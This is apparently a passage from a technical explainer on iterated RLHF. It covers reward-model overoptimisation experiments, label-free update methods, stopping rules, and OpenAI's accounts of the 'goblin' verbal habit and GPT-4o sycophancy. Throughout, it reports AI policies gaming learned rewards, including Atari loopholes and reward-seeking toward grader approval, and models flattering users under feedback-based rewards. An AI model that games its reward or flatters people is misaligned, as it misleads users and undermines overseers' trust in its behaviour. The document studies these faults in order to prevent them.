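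The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The honesty documents also described situations similar to the promise test, which may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Unintended differences between the documents could favour one party, but they would not explain why the gap grew between versions given the same documents. For a new model, a gap of zero would be hard to interpret because the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

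Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than the fault in CoinRun. A developer can move the coin, but cannot separate reward from the grader's approval, because whatever earns reward in training has that approval by definition. More varied tasks make narrower cues unreliable, but the grader's approval still predicts reward. In line with this, *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model, suggests that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. This is still a hypothesis, but it runs against the usual advice to add variety. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring the grader gap during training, when a sudden rise could also reveal that the grader has begun to reward something the developers did not intend.

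## Collecting new feedback after the policy has changed

If the old comparisons contain no example of what the policy now does, the developer has to ask people again. This turns the training sequence into a loop:

1. The current policy produces new behaviour.
2. People compare samples of it.
3. The developer combines these comparisons with the earlier ones and retrains the reward model.
4. The policy trains on the new reward, and the loop starts again.

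DAgger applies the same idea to demonstrations. Each round also changes the mix of old and new data. If people judge 1,000 pairs per round and the developer keeps them all, the newest pairs make up half the data in the second round and a quarter in the fourth.

The mixture of old and new comparisons affects what the reward model learns. In the earlier example, people liked answers of middle length best, but the reward model had a single weight for length. That weight was +0.54 with comparisons from the starting policy and −0.54 with comparisons from the optimised one. A developer who keeps only the newest comparisons therefore rewards long answers in one round and short ones in the next. Comparisons of short answers would then make the weight positive again. An equal mixture of both sets gives a weight of 0. If the policy then returns to its starting behaviour and a third set is added to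 the mixture, the weight rises to only about +0.17. Mixing makes the swings smaller, but the reward model still can't favour the middle length.

### What a new round can reveal

A robot may be meant to pick large boxes but have a reward model that relies entirely on colour, favouring red. If the warehouse contains small red boxes, the robot will pick them up and people will object. Optimising the policy has then produced the comparison between colour and size that the original data lacked. But if every large box in the warehouse is red and every small one is blue, the robot picks the right boxes and people approve, so the reward model keeps relying on colour and the error goes unnoticed until the stock changes.

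New rounds of feedback also can't correct reliance on a cue that influences the judges. If people choose answers because they are flattering, additional comparisons will also favor flattery.

Judges who dislike a cue can penalize it only if it differs between the two options. Suppose the policy flatters the user in a share $q$ of its answers, and people compare pairs of these answers. Exactly one answer flatters in $2q(1-q)$ of the pairs, which is 50% for $q = 0.5$, 18% for $q = 0.9$ and 2% for $q = 0.99$. When nearly all of a policy's answers show a bad habit, almost none of the comparisons can therefore count against that habit. Pairing new answers with answers from an earlier policy avoids this problem. If the earlier policy never flattered, a share $q$ of the mixed pairs would be informative.

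### Early evidence from robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of labels matters by collecting the same number of simulated judgements either throughout training or only at the beginning. Training on the early labels alone worked poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. This was a harsh test because the early labels were for the behaviour of an untrained policy. A language model that has already learned from demonstrations starts with much more useful behaviour to judge.

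In the main experiments, the labelling rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training time received the same number of labels. Labels came fastest early in training, but the reward model kept adapting throughout. Human contractors could follow this schedule only roughly. On most Atari games, their labels worked about as well as or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. One possible reason for the gap is that people labelled at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour.

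In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games, starting from human demonstrations. The full schedule had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 spread over training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than collecting labels throughout training, even though the new policy had a finished reward model from the start. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found loopholes in the reward.

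Ibarz and colleagues found that policies persistently exploited the learned reward only when it was frozen. When annotators kept providing labels during training, the learned reward sometimes rose while the score fell, especially if the labels were noisy, but these episodes were temporary. Annotators could mark a loophole as bad as soon as the policy began to use it often.

Most of these labels came from a program that knew the game score. Real annotators preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, although they were instructed to judge only the visible outcome. Ibarz and colleagues found that these preferences created "reward pits", where the policy repeated fruitless behaviour. More labels would not have solved this problem. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human labels were clearly worse than simulated ones. Part of the difference in Montezuma's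 Revenge came from a disagreement about the goal, since people penalised the character's death and the game score does not.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the loop in language models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, and its score was treated as the true reward. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of answers that the latest policy had written to 1,000 instructions. Each new reward model started from the same base model. Most configurations were run with eight random seeds.

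The researchers varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them | Keeping all worked best, and the sample was slightly better than the newest only |
| Reward to optimise | Newest model; average score of all models; lowest score of all models; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
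| Starting point for the policy | Original policy; a blend of earlier policies; newest policy | The original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences with all three ways of combining the data. Keeping every comparison gave the highest true reward, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and this advantage was already visible in the second round. However, keeping every comparison also makes reward model training longer. Over four rounds, the model processes 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 if the developer uses only the newest.

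More data can explain only part of the improvement. When trained on only the newest comparisons, the fourth reward model learned from 1,000 labels, as many as the first, but optimisation against it did not cause the same collapse. This suggests that it also matters which policy produced the labelled answers.

Averaging the scores of all reward models so far was not significantly better than using only the newest one, and it required running several models at once. When each reward model had 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both performed substantially better and came close to the results of keeping all the data. Averaging the models' parameters avoids running several models, but its results differed from those of the other methods only at moderate divergences.

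**Restarting the policy.** Continuing to train the newest policy in each round saves computation but keeps its faults. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. In the third and fourth rounds, their average true reward stayed at or below zero, and their answers had lost so much variety that there was little left to optimise. Blending the parameters of earlier policies gave steady improvement, particularly with the larger reward model, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover. Restarting from the original policy avoided these problems, though it limits how far the policy can develop.

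Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of learned and true rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences in every round, so a small gap between the averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers.

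These results come from small models and a judge without human weaknesses. The same model provided the labels and the final scores, so the experiment could not detect a cue that sways the judge. The results still agree with the Atari evidence that fresh labels help, and they are more encouraging than Tien and colleagues' robot test, in which 50 rounds of new comparisons failed to repair the policy.

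### When retraining chases the errors

Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model can fail even if all the labels are correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how a policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected that error, the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is inaccurate.

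In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units largely fixed this, as did training on all past samples. Training on the 500 most recent samples did not reliably help. Keeping all past samples also helped in the language-model results above.

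Gauthier and colleagues also propose changing what the policy optimises. In its simplest form, their method adds to each answer's score a multiple of

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - r_{\text{old}}(x,y),$$

the change in its reward between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably overrated it and may still do so. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, an AI judge preferred a version of this method to ordinary iterated training in 242 cases and the reverse in 201, with 374 ties. The gain is small. A version that also consulted the simulated judge while selecting answers won 63% of the decided cases, but with real people it would need many more labels.

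### Substitutes for new human labels

Several methods update the reward model without asking anyone. They are cheaper, but each replaces people's answers with an assumption.

**Matching new answers to old ones.** Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, introduce DIAL, which uses labelled old answers and unlabelled new ones. A critic network learns to tell the two sets apart from the reward model's internal representations. The reward model learns to make them indistinguishable while still predicting the old labels. They prove that

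$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}K W,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's error on each set and $K$ limits how fast its score can change between similar answers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the old answers to turn them into the new ones.

In the bound, $W$ is the distance between the answers themselves, but training reduces the distance between their internal representations. Two answers can end up with the same representation even though people would judge them differently. Matching could also do harm after heavy optimisation, if most new answers exploit the reward model. Half of the labelled answers are preferred ones, so making the representations of the new answers look like those of the labelled answers would then place many bad answers among the preferred ones.

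Wu and Choudhury tested the method on 227 borderline requests, such as how to "kill" a Python process, where the correct response was either to comply or to refuse. After each of 20 passes of policy training, the policy wrote one new answer per request, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these answers. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set, averaged over three runs. Wu and Choudhury did not compare DIAL with a reward model that received fresh labels.

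A separate test included a spurious cue. The model had to find the odd item in a list of five foods, and the labelled lists each had four items of one category, such as fruit. An ordinary reward model could learn the rule "not a fruit", which fails on lists of vegetables. DIAL raised average accuracy on new categories from 32% to 56%, where random guessing would score 20%. But Wu and Choudhury describe a case where DIAL would keep the wrong rule. If the odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the labelled lists and a fruit among vegetables in the new ones, the model can match the two sets and still choose whatever isn't a fruit.

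Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, train the policy and the reward model on each other's output. The policy first learns from answers ranked by the reward model. The new and old policies then answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new policy's answers. The method assumes that these answers are better, and no person checks whether they are.

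With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1% in two rounds, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of direct preference optimisation with a fixed reward model. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because its accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

But the labels can reinforce an existing error. Suppose that the old reward model overrates flattery and training raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60%. If the two policies' answers to each prompt flatter independently, only the new answer flatters in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of pairs, and only the old answer in $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$. Because the new policy's answer is always labeled the winner, the flattering answer wins 86% of the pairs that differ in flattery. A reward model trained on these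 labels would give flattery a weight of about 1.8, whereas labels from people who don't care about flattery would give it a weight of 0.

Shi and colleagues filter the labels, but the filter removes pairs where the old reward model strongly preferred the old answer. Such a pair may be mislabeled, or it may be evidence that would have corrected the reward model. In the second round, the first after retraining the reward model, answers became 12% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 24% longer on another benchmark. The longer answers may have been more complete, though only an AI judge, GPT-4, compared them.

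Ibarz and colleagues had already used a similar shortcut, labelling clips from human demonstrations as better than clips from the early policy. It helped in three games where exploration is hard, but hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrators hadn't used the best strategy. Automatic labels are therefore reliable only if the assumption behind them holds, which a developer can check by having people judge just a few hundred of the labelled pairs.

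### Spending 1,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 comparisons, each between two answers from the current policy, and must decide whether to collect them all at the start or in four rounds of 250. The reward model overrates one kind of bad answer, which the starting policy produces once in 1,000 answers. After one round of optimisation, this kind makes up 30% of the output.

| | All at the start | Four rounds |
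|---|---|---|
| Comparisons before the first optimisation | 1,000 | 250 |
| Of these, pairs with exactly one bad answer | 2 | 0.5 |
| Such pairs in the second round | None collected | 105 |

If the developer collects all the labels at the start, the reward model's training data includes about two relevant pairs, too few to learn from if the judges make occasional mistakes. Spreading the labels over four rounds provides about 105 relevant pairs in the second round alone. The first reward model is weaker, though, with about twice the random error, because it has a quarter of the data. If the developer keeps all the comparisons, the final reward model is still trained on 1,000.

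Four rounds are better under the following assumptions:

- optimisation makes errors common that were rare at the start;
- judges recognise these errors;
- 250 labels are enough to move the policy in a useful direction;
- repeating the training is affordable.

Collecting all the feedback at once is better if the policy will change little, as when the system only picks the best of four answers, or if the starting policy's answers already separate the causes from the cues. It may also be better if 250 labels are too few for the reward model to learn anything, because a policy optimised against that model would mostly produce new kinds of noise for people to judge. The minimum number of labels depends on the task, and ranged from hundreds of comparisons for Christiano and colleagues' robots to about 2,000 for Gao and colleagues' language models.

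A compromise is to collect 400 comparisons at the start and 200 after each of three optimisations. Little direct evidence exists for choosing the exact split. Wolf and colleagues added 1,000 labels in every round and did not test a fixed total. Christiano and colleagues kept the total fixed but started with an untrained policy.

### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop retraining and keep the previous policy when people who compare the two policies' answers without knowing their source no longer prefer the new policy. These comparisons should use new prompts and stay out of the reward model's training data until the developer has decided whether to stop.

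People have to judge the comparisons between the new policy and the previous one. Shi and colleagues stop if the best new version of the policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the previous one, but they score the comparisons with the reward model that they have just used to train the policy. A policy that exploits this reward model passes easily. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, the spinning arm would have passed against a policy that reached the target.

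The human version of the rule can stop too early because later rounds bring smaller gains, which are harder to detect. With 200 comparisons, a win rate must exceed about 56% to be significantly above 50% in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If people truly prefer the new policy 55% of the time, the test detects this in only about 41% of cases. More comparisons would make small gains easier to detect, but they use labels that could have trained the reward model.

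Another sign that the loop has settled is that retraining hardly changes the reward model. Wolf and colleagues relate this to performative stability, where a model stays optimal for the data its own use produces. The loop may never reach this point, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy.

A stable reward model can still be wrong. The robot in the warehouse where all large boxes are red would pass both tests, since people approve of its choices and new comparisons don't change the reward model. A policy that flatters its judges could pass too. Before they stop collecting feedback, developers should change suspected cues by hand, for example by painting some large boxes blue, and have more careful judges check a sample of the answers.

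## Tracing a spurious reward in a released model

A fault that the developer's tests miss may appear after release, when far more people use the model for more varied requests. The developer then has to trace its cause, which may be a reward signal, the training data or the instructions the model receives in use. OpenAI has published accounts of two such faults in ChatGPT, one a harmless verbal habit and the other flattery.

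### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score had collapsed, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

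The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy made up 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so responses with Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as those without it. The analysis did not show what caused the habit. The instructions themselves encourage whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games. A third of the mentions also came from responses without the personality.

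OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Because the comparison uses outputs for the same task, the difference can't have come from what users asked. But answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those. Changing only the word, as in the counterfactual tests that developers can run before release, would show whether the reward favoured the word itself. The percentage also doesn't show how large the advantage was, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number consistent with the percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent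 and each was equally likely to favour creature words or not, 16 or more of the 21 would favour them 1.3% of the time.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, so it tracked mentions during training both with and without those instructions. The rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. All the personalities share one network, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the others.

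Later training can reinforce the habit, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as demonstrations for the next round. If the reward favours playful answers and some of these mention goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins as well as to be playful. Its outputs then mention goblins more often, and they can enter later training data.

A habit that spreads this way can grow quickly from a low level. Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin, these answers are twice as likely as others to enter the next training set, and each new model mentions goblins at the same rate as its training data. The share rises to 2% after one round and 24% after five.

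OpenAI searched the demonstrations for GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the Nerdy instructions alone did not cause the habit.

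As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An instruction like this can suppress the words, but it doesn't undo what the model has learned.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, ChatGPT had a more serious fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

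The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

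A simple calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can fail together. Suppose the total reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{user}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on signals that favour agreement. A flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the user signal, so its total advantage is $3w-1$. If each of two changes adds 0.2 to $w$, starting from zero, either change alone leaves the flattering answer 0.4 points behind. Together they put it 0.2 points ahead.

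OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which could share the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were not specifically testing for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

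After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. Testers' concerns could now block a launch even if the measured results were good. OpenAI also planned an optional early test phase for users. These changes address the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* warns that standard sycophancy tests may miss harmful behaviour that emerges from training on user feedback.

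### Why users' ratings are a selected sample

Unlike paid annotators, users choose which answers to rate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction. These reactions were concentrated in areas such as companionship and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation.

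Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the reactions. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual reaction rate across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for reactions. They then used it as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety. A low weight on this reward raised the number of reactions by 9.7% and a higher weight raised it by 28%, but the higher weight also reduced helpfulness more. The policy sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!".

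This resembles the brake light example. A good conversation can lead to both a warm goodbye and a reaction, but a goodbye doesn't make the conversation good. The high correlation showed that the reward model could predict reactions, but it didn't show that reactions measured quality.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found similar problems in Meta's character chatbots:

- Users often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions.
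- They tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score the type of conversation instead of the answer.
- The reward model also relied too much on users' satisfaction with earlier messages.

Because of these problems, Nie and colleagues used such models only to help select training examples, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

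Selection in which answers users rate can even reverse their apparent preference. Suppose users like 700 of 1,000 candid answers and 600 of 1,000 flattering ones. If they give a thumbs-up to 2% of the candid answers they like and 5% of the flattering answers they like, the candid answers receive 14 thumbs-ups and the flattering ones 30, although users liked the candid answers more often.

### Correcting for who gives feedback

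Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, propose a correction for this selection, based on how likely users are to rate each answer. The method has the same name as the one that splits a reward model's internal representation, but works differently. In its basic form, this kind of weighting gives the loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the reward model's loss on answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if a user rated the answer and 0 otherwise. The propensity $p_i$ is the chance of a rating. An answer with a 2% chance therefore counts 50 times if someone does rate it. Since the average of $o_i$ is $p_i$, the expected value of the sum is the average loss over all answers, including unrated ones.

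The method also models how rating errors arise and adjusts the loss to account for them. Wang, Pan and colleagues report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks.

The weights have to account for how people's opinions affect whether they rate an answer. Suppose half of users like an answer and half dislike it, but 4% of those who like it leave a rating and only 1% of the others do. Then 80% of the ratings are positive. Giving every rating of this answer the same weight leaves the positive share at 80%.

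Propensities are also hard to estimate from the ratings alone. If 1.4% of answers receive a thumbs-up, users may like 70% of them and rate 2% of those they like, or like 28% and rate 5%. Both explanations fit the total equally well, just as different weights for size and colour did in the box example.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for signals that are only ever positive, such as copying an answer. Its method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that the user liked the answer and the probability that they would act on it. The resulting correction is provably unbiased if these probabilities are right, but real feedback logs alone aren't enough to check them.

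They tested it on public datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which positive ratings a developer would see. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Simple propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

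Simple weights barely helped and made the result worse on HelpSteer, because the method still treated every answer without positive feedback as disliked. The researchers also tested feedback rates from 10% to 90% of liked answers. Real feedback can be much rarer. If users liked half of Meta's messages, a 0.1% reaction rate would mean only 0.2% of liked messages received a reaction.

Even a perfect correction for selection wouldn't remove flattery if users really do prefer flattering answers at the moment they rate them.

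### Finding the cause of a new fault

OpenAI's goblin investigation suggests a procedure that developers can use for other faults, with a few additions:

1. Measure how often the behaviour occurs for each model version, personality and type of request. Then run the same prompts under each condition, since users choose their own settings.
2. Compare the rewards for matched outputs with and without the suspected cue, separately for each reward signal. Confirm the result by changing only the cue.
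3. Search the demonstrations, comparisons and prompts for the cue, and check whether it is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.
4. Remove the suspected signal, retrain the model and repeat the first measurement.

The third step matters because the reward may not be the only source of the behaviour. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, but the policy's average emoji count per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying emojis from earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model could also have favoured an enthusiastic tone that often comes with emojis, so changing the earlier messages by hand would be a useful further test.

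The fourth step should separate the effect of the reward from that of the training data. A developer could train four versions of a small model: one with the original setup, one without the reward signal, one with filtered data, and one with both changes. OpenAI made both changes, so a later fall in goblin mentions wouldn't show which mattered more.

This procedure is harder to apply to flattery. A program can search for the word "goblin", but a person or another model has to recognise flattery, and AI judges can also prefer flattering answers.

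Developers can also look for disagreement between measurements before users complain. The reward models that Nie and colleagues used scored the twelfth version of their chatbot higher than the previous one in 70.7% of cases on user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live trial, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning of overoptimisation. However, the 65% threshold comes from only a few releases, and engagement is itself an imperfect measure of what users want.

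### What a company's account cannot establish

Outsiders can test a released model's behaviour, but they usually can't score its outputs with the original reward signals or search its training data. So they can't check OpenAI's figure of 76.2% or whether another signal also favoured creature words. OpenAI's account gives no measurements from a model trained after the reward was removed.

The explanation for GPT-4o is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, or using each reward signal to score matched pairs of flattering and candid answers. The explanation is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

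An account can also leave out important facts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer report, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback but didn't mention the testers' concerns. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that first post "relatively thin" and later welcomed the second as much more detailed. OpenAI's admission that it had overruled its testers is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. Its promises to change are weaker evidence, since outsiders can only compare them with what it does later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for sycophancy.

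Published incidents don't show how common such faults are either. Like users' ratings, they are a selected sample, limited to faults that someone noticed and the company chose to explain.
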